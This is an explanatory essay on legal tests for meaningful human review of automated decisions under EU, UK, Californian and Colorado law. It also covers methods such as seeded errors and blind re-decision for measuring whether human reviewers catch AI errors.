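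A high acceptance rate is also poor evidence of careless review. If 97% of the model's rejections are right, a recruiter who investigates every one and never makes a mistake will still accept the model's decision in "almost all cases". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addressed this in 2019, when Article 22 still applied there. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO's view was that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers both routinely agree with the AI and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. An employer would therefore need evidence of how its recruiters checked the rejections, in addition to their rate of agreement.

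Enforcement has been easier where there was no reviewer at all. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes what seems to be the same case, without naming the company, in which a platform's system deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings and nobody assessed them. The company can still appeal. *Automated Decision-Making* adds that a nominal review or routine approval is "unlikely to be sufficient", which is a reasonable prediction, but this case didn't decide that question. So the recruiter's review would probably fail under Article 22, but neither SCHUFA nor the fine settles how much more she would have to do.

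### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. A model's assessment of someone's career probably counts as profiling, which would make it harder for an employer to show that human involvement was meaningful.

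Failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. The employer can usually still automate the decision, but it must tell the applicant about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Inside Privacy quotes the ICO's description of the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

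Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess the decision while she can still change it, and have both the authority to alter the outcome and real influence over it. She needs training in the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision. She has to review every decision, because spot checks leave the others without human involvement. The employer should keep a record of how she was involved.

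The guidance gives an example of meaningful involvement in which an HR manager reviews the data from an automated clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness. The recruiter, however, read only the model's account of the CV and not the CV itself. She has the authority and training, and she acted before the rejection took effect, but she probably fails the requirement to consider the relevant data. The employer could reply that she got the decisive fact, the length of the applicant's experience, from the rationale. That argument is weak here because the rationale had the length wrong, but the Act's wording doesn't rule it out.

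The draft's reference to the data "on which the decision was based" also leaves a gap, since in the housing example it would leave out the sister's note. An older summary of guidance from the ICO and the EU's data protection board set a broader standard, under which reviewers should consider all available input data and other factors.

These criteria could still change. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, final guidance was promised for the summer, and a statutory code was not expected to take effect until 2027. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also declare that human involvement is, or is not, meaningful in particular kinds of cases, which could settle the recruiter's case either way.

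Many organisations may fall short of what the law requires. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The recruiter would pass that test because she had the opportunity, even though she didn't use it.

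### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulations apply to businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making, as the state's privacy agency confirms in *FSOR Appendix B*. A business that already uses such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations do not apply to a tool if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. National Law Review lists what that person must do:

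- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The recruiter has the authority, and her training may have taught her to interpret the output. But she didn't open the CV, which is relevant to a job application. Her failure is clearer in California than in the UK because, even if agreeing with a clear rationale counts as analysing it, she ignored other relevant information.

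Littler, a law firm that represents employers, notes that these rules don't cover a tool if human involvement is adequate, but concedes that this much involvement may not always be practical. Another exception lets a business offer a human appeal instead. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the person who hears the appeal must also analyse the output, know how to interpret it and be able to change the decision.

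Colorado's law works differently. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act, which will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it. It applies whenever a system's output "materially influences" an important decision, for example by recommending one, even if the recruiter approves the recommendation.

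Colorado instead requires review after the decision, if the applicant requests it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the reviewer must have authority to override the decision, training in how to review it, and enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not "default to the system output".

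This is the clearest of these tests for someone who reads only a rationale. The CV is primary evidence and the rationale is not, so a 40-second review like the recruiter's would fail if the applicant had asked for reconsideration. But the law doesn't apply that standard to the original rejection, and the company has to offer the later review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with 50,000 rejected applicants may argue that it can't afford to review many of them. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules that clarify the duty.

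The law is also unclear about some written rationales, because it excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or present information for human review. A model that recommends "reject" does not qualify for this exclusion, but the company could remove that word and keep a summary that dwells on the applicant's single year of management. The law still covers a summarising system if it produces an "inference that materially influences" the outcome, so lawyers could argue about how slanted a summary has to be for the law to apply.

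### Awareness under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those for recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. After a postponement, the duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. National Law Review points out that a recruitment system can be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision, so a company can't avoid these duties by having a recruiter sign off.

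Article 14 mainly requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties fall on the organisations, not on the recruiter personally. Even if the company trained her, warned her about automation bias and let her override any recommendation, she could still approve the wrong rejection in 40 seconds. It is unclear whether the company would then have broken the law. The required "support" might include enough time to read CVs, in which case 500 applications a day would be strong evidence against the company. If she had plenty of time and chose to skim, the case would be harder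 to decide.

Knowing about automation bias also protects reviewers only modestly. The students in Skitka's study and the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment had been warned about their aids, but flawed advice still influenced them.

### Green's objection

The tests above assume that reviewers will catch errors if they have the authority and look properly. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies require.

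In Green's view, this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective, because they legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a controversial algorithm can point to the reviewer as a safeguard instead of showing that the algorithm is good enough. If the law restricts only fully automated decisions, the agency can avoid the restriction by having a person rubber-stamp the output. Green argues that requiring "meaningful" oversight, which is meant to close this loophole, still relies on abilities that people lack, such as recognising when to override an algorithm and not depending on it too much.

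Suppose the company responds to the law by making its recruiter open every CV and write a note about it. She would probably pass all the tests, and in this case she might well find the missing 18 months. But nobody would know how many other wrong rejections she catches. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, even long research did not help participants outperform the model.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) similarly distinguishes human presence from human judgment. He cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who find the legal division between automated and human decisions too simple because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally controls.

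Green's objection applies even if human review sometimes works, because a law shouldn't assume that reviewers catch enough errors in every office. His claim about human ability is too sweeping if it means that review never works. People in Mishra and colleagues' car-price experiment caught some errors, and reviewers do better when they can check a claim quickly. His evidence also predates the widespread use of language models to write rationales.

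### Evidence before use

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must justify using it for the decision in question and give empirical evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. Walter (2023) similarly proposed that the AI Act rely on human overseers only when they have been shown to prevent harm in the case at hand. Walter also complained that the draft Act gave no consideration to human error in supervision, but this was overstated because the draft already mentioned automation bias.

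The company has to show under the current tests that its recruiter had authority and took part properly. Under Green's approach, it would have to show before launch that recruiters working with these rationales catch wrong rejections. If they caught only one in ten, the company could not count them as a safeguard and would have to improve the model, change the review or give up the plan.

A trial before launch cannot show how people will behave a year later. Spatola reports that in his research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance, and people then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. The company would therefore have to repeat its tests. Public approval is also easier to imagine for a city's housing office than for a private employer.

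It is also unclear what the company should do in the meantime. Its recruiters presumably made mistakes before it had a model, and nobody required it to measure those mistakes. If a law blocks the model until the company has good evidence, applicants may be left with a worse process in which recruiters work without the model.

### Accountability, discretion and being heard

Human review is meant to provide accountability as well as catch errors. Green argues that it often weakens accountability, because it lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. The recruiter could take the blame for a mistake that the workload the company set made almost inevitable. Review therefore supports accountability only if the organisation remains answerable for the system and working conditions it chose.

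A person can also use discretion. Suppose an applicant has managed staff for only 20 months, but did so in a field hospital during a war. A model that recommends "reject" has applied the two-year rule correctly, and any override would count as a mistake in a test of accuracy, but a sensible recruiter might still interview her. Green recognises the value of this kind of discretion, and of treating people with dignity, but a recruiter who only confirms that 20 months is less than two years is not using discretion.

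The best reason for human review may be that it gives people a chance to be heard. The rejected applicant knows that her work as a "coordinator" meant managing 12 people. If she can tell someone who is willing to reconsider, that person learns something that neither the model nor the first recruiter knew. This supports a proper review after the applicant has seen the reasons, as in Colorado, more than a quick approval beforehand. But many people will never ask for a review, just as most patients don't appeal when an insurer refuses them care.

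Prospect defended Article 22 when the UK government proposed abolishing it, partly because lay people can find complex algorithms virtually impossible to understand. This difficulty is a good reason to let people challenge a decision, but it also makes human review less reliable, because most recruiters and caseworkers are lay people too.

### When review makes decisions worse

Green worries that human review does too little to justify using a flawed model. Another concern is that reviewers might interfere with a good model. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI systems and the two together performed.

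On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was small but statistically significant, at about 0.23 standard deviations. It was concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating content. Combinations tended to outperform both people and AI when people were the better of the two, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

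A legal duty to review could therefore lower accuracy in the offices that have the best models. An employer could cite the finding as a reason to remove the recruiter, but Green's argument would lead it to show that the recruiter and model work well together before using the model, or else not use it.

The meta-analysis isn't enough to justify the employer's position. Comparing with the better of the two requires knowing which is better, and an employer that has tested neither its recruiters nor its model on its own applicants doesn't know. A legislature may also reasonably accept lower accuracy overall if review prevents some wrongful refusals, or if it values accountability for its own sake.

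The finding is also less relevant when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. A recruiter who rereads the same CV is repeating a task that the model may do better. If she phones the applicant and asks what a coordinator does, she can add information that wasn't in the CV.

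## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers are reviewing?

Green wants organisations to show that their reviewers catch errors, but most of the figures that an office can easily collect don't measure the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch. These figures include how often reviewers override the model, how long each file stays open, and how many reviewers say in a survey that they find the rationales useful.

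### What a 2% override rate can mean

Suppose the housing office's model is wrong on 20 of 1,000 files, and the caseworkers override 20 recommendations. The override rate is 2% whether they caught every error or overrode 20 correct recommendations and caught none.

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations 95% of the time. According to the EDPS, this may reflect trust in the tool, but it also raises doubts about whether officers were judging for themselves.

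An override rate is more informative when the office also knows the model's error rate, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the two. If the model is wrong on 10% of files and reviewers override 2%, they can't have caught more than a fifth of its errors. The paper adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is fair over thousands of files, but over a short period there may be no errors to catch. If a model errs once in 500 files, there is a 90% chance that a batch of 50 contains none.

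Time on screen can expose extreme cases, such as a 30-page file closed after five seconds, but a file may stay open for 20 minutes because the caseworker is on the phone. Speed and confidence are also unreliable measures. In a user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Satisfaction with rationales is no better, because participants in Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment rated the rationales for right and wrong answers almost equally.

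*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record a reason even when they agree with the model, and that someone audit a sample of these agreements. If a caseworker's note mentions a document that the model's rationale leaves out, she has probably opened the case file. If the note only paraphrases the rationale, the auditor learns little about whether she did.

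### Planting errors among real files

The most direct test is to plant cases with recommendations known to be wrong (seeded errors) and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports have done something similar for years with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the machine shows that the item was not real, and she inspects the bag again without the added image.

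In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also analysed 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who found more of the projected items were also more likely to find the real ones, so the projected images measure a relevant skill. But screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, less than their score on the projected images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on the projected images should not be expected to catch 90% of actual threats.

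A housing office could plant errors in six steps:

1. An audit team collects mistakes that the model has really made, for example from successful appeals, and builds invented claims around them.
2. Two experienced caseworkers agree on the correct decision for each claim without seeing any output from the model.
3. The team attaches a wrong recommendation, with a rationale in the model's usual style.
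4. It puts the case number on a hidden list. The office's software blocks letters, payments and transfers to other agencies for every number on that list.
5. A caseworker decides the claim in her normal queue. The software records her decision and then tells her that it was a test.
6. The team deletes the claim from the office's statistics and from any data that will train the next model.

The team should also plant some claims with correct recommendations, because a caseworker who overrides everything would catch every seeded error. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) make this point about airport screening in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. Among 333 cabin baggage screeners, individuals raised alarms at rates from 0% to 19% when the machine had not projected a threat image, so some of the differences in their scores may have come from how readily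 they raised alarms.

Using invented claimants keeps the risk to real ones low. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes planted anomalies, but only where they don't adversely affect individuals. If the office put a false "reject" on a real claimant's file, a software fault could leave her without an allowance. With invented claims, the main effect on real claimants is a slightly longer queue.

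The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, has shown that an organisation can plant realistic test cases, though it takes a lot of work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory's quality staff submitted 973 mock cases between 2015 and 2018. Analysts finished 901 of these and recognised 51 as tests, not counting 40 checks that they knew about in advance. They recognised some mock cases because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff started writing with their nondominant hand.

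The laboratory also had to keep the mock evidence out of real investigations. It registered volunteers' fingerprints under aliases in the local database only, and used an internal list of DNA profiles to stop the mock ones from entering the national database. The quality staff warned each officer whose name they had used, in case an analyst called with a question.

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 mock cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. All 901 results were satisfactory under the laboratory's criteria, which accept "inconclusive" as an answer. The examiners never declared a false match or a false exclusion, but they answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a known answer. There was often good reason to accept this answer, because the laboratory had deliberately submitted some poor evidence. A housing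 office that counted "refer to a senior colleague" as a pass could also report no failures, even if its caseworkers rarely settled a difficult claim.

Seeded errors can't measure how often reviewers miss kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant. Seeding may also raise the catch rate it is meant to measure, because it makes errors more common and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. The higher catch rate benefits claimants for as long as the programme continues.

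### Deciding a sample again without the recommendation

Blind re-decision can find mistakes that the audit team did not anticipate. The office draws a random sample of decided files, and a different caseworker decides each one again from the documents, without seeing the model's output or the first caseworker's decision. If the two decisions differ, a third person works out which is right.

The Houston laboratory does something similar with real and mock firearms cases by hiding the first examiner's notes and conclusions from a second examiner who verifies the work. The two examiners disagreed in eight of 40 such verifications, and each time they reached agreement after discussing the evidence.

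Suppose the housing office re-decides 300 refusals that its caseworkers had accepted and finds nine that were wrong. It can estimate that 3% of accepted refusals are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6% to 5.6%. But it won't know whether the caseworkers skimmed those nine files or read them carefully and misjudged them. The caseworker who first accepted a refusal and the one who re-decides it may also misunderstand the same rule and agree on a wrong decision. For a judgement such as whether a claimant is credible, two careful people can disagree without either being clearly wrong.

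The office should sample refusals separately from approvals. The ICO describes how a hiring manager may weigh a successful candidate's responses but reject another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. In a mixed sample, the careful reviews could hide the careless ones. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate, but precision depends mostly on the number of files sampled. Ten per cent of 500 refusals is only 50 files, while 10% of 100,000 is 10,000, far more than most offices need.

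Deciding a sample of cases a second time poses little risk to the claimants if the office holds their letters until the second decision. If it samples old files instead, some claimants have already gone without money they were owed, and the office has to reopen their claims. It also has to search for similar mistakes outside the sample, or the people affected by them will get nothing from the audit.

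The EDPS checklist also recommends periodically testing how well reviewers decide without the system. If caseworkers catch 45% of seeded errors with the model's output on screen but decide 80% of the same claims correctly without it, they know the work, and the office should change the review procedure. If they do badly both with and without the output, they need training.

### Hiding the rationale at random

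To measure the rationale's effect, the office can have its software hide the rationale on a random half of the files while still showing the recommendation. The office then compares the two halves on how often reviewers accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one half has harder files, and seeded errors provide wrong recommendations so that the office doesn't have to search for real ones.

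This test can't show whether either form of review is good enough, since reviewers might catch only 20% of errors both with and without the rationale. Caseworkers who see both kinds of file may also become suspicious of recommendations without reasons, as some of Kim and colleagues' participants did. The office could reduce this effect by showing rationales only in alternate months, but a change in workload between months could distort the comparison.

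Unlike planting errors, withholding the rationale at random has to involve real claimants, because caseworkers would soon recognise the seeded files if the software hid the rationale only on those. Some real claimants will get the worse form of review. This is easier to defend while nobody knows which form is worse, so the office should decide in advance what result would end the trial. It can also have a second caseworker check refusals during the trial, after the software has recorded the original decision.

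### Comparing outcomes for similar people

None of these tests would reliably reveal the unfairness between Emre and Jonas, who had almost identical careers but received different recommendations. To detect it, the company could create pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, send them to different recruiters and compare the final decisions. It could also compare the outcomes of real applicants with similar qualifications.

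The company should make the comparison before and after review. Suppose the model recommends rejecting 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 36 of 100 similar applicants in another. If the recruiters then reject 39 and 32, they have widened the gap from four percentage points to seven, even though they rejected fewer applicants in each group than the model recommended.

The comparison can't show which individuals were wrongly rejected, and real applicants who look alike on paper may differ in ways the data don't record. Invented pairs pose little risk to anyone, but comparing real people may require data on ethnicity or religion, which the company has to protect. Comparing real people also helps those already rejected only if the company reopens their applications.

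### How many files are enough?

To estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, an office needs

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 seeded errors.

Finding out whether a rationale lowers the catch rate takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35%, the usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.15² ≈ 166

in each condition, and a slightly stricter version gives 170.

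Both calculations treat every decision as independent, which would be reasonable if each came from a different reviewer. But a careful reviewer tends to catch most of her seeded errors and a careless one to miss most of hers, so eight decisions from one person contain less information than eight from different people. The correction is to multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of seeded files per reviewer and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's results are, from 0 to 1. With eight files each and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7.

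| What the organisation wants to know | Files needed, one per reviewer | Files needed, eight per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate near 50%, to within 10 points | 96 | About 163 |
| Whether a rationale lowers the catch rate from 50% to 35% | 170 per condition | About 289 per condition |
| Whether rejection rates of 40% and 36% really differ | About 2,300 per group | About 3,900 per group |

The correction is smaller if every reviewer works under both conditions, because each reviewer's carefulness then affects both sides of the comparison. It is also smaller if the office only wants to know the current average for its own staff. Reusing the same few seeded files creates a similar problem, because the result then depends heavily on how hard those files are.

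Scoring one person takes far longer than scoring a team. In airport data from Buser and colleagues, a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum, required 93 tests per screener at first, rising to 189 over the four years as scores approached the maximum. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener, which took 159 to 324 tests. If 12 caseworkers each decide 40 files a day and one file in 100 is a test, the team will face 96 tests in four weeks. Each caseworker will face only two a week, so she would need almost a year to reach 100.

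### Objections from staff and managers

Staff may see hidden tests as a trap. The ICO's *What do we need to do if we use monitoring tools* warns that solely automated decisions and profiling can put workers' rights at risk. If software disciplined a caseworker for missing three of five seeded errors, she would be treated as badly as the claimants she is supposed to protect. The score would also be weak evidence, because a reviewer who normally catches 70% of errors will miss at least three out of five in about one such test in six.

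The office can reduce these fears by telling staff that the tests exist, reporting results for the team and using individual results only as private feedback. The EDPS wants failures to trigger an investigation of the whole system rather than a search for someone to blame. The Houston laboratory made detection a game, giving analysts a gift card for correctly identifying a mock case and fining them $1 for wrongly suspecting a real one.

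Test results can also support staff complaints about workload. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study that used projected images to test screeners and found that their detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. If caseworkers catch fewer seeded errors after their thirtieth file of the day, they have good evidence against a quota of 40 files a day.

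Managers are more likely to object to the staff time involved. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme like Houston's, which aimed for about 70 mock cases a month, needs at least two full-time staff. A single audit takes less. If an invented housing claim takes two hours to build and ten minutes to review, 96 of them take 208 hours, or about five weeks' work for one person.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) suggests that testing reviewers may be worth paying for. This simulation of US food-aid payments assumed that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. When the researchers lowered the reviewers' rate to 60%, reviewing only the cases the AI flagged met the target in 17 jurisdictions. Lowering the AI's rate to 60% instead also left 17 jurisdictions meeting the target. An agency that pays to test its model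 therefore has as much reason to test its reviewers.

Seeded errors could also reduce the reward needed for each caught error. In the earlier example with one real error in 500 files, the office had to pay €1,875 per caught error to make a proper check worthwhile. If one file in 50 contains a seeded error, a reward of about €190 is enough, and nobody has to confirm a seeded error because the office already knows the answer. The total cost per check stays at about €3, but caseworkers receive rewards often enough to notice them.

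Regulators already recommend parts of such a programme. The ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to log overrides with reasons and to document their sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rates. It also lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. But it does not set a minimum catch rate, and the EDPS has called for standard measures of how well human oversight performs. Until regulators agree on such measures, an organisation has to choose its own pass mark, and should do so before it sees the results.
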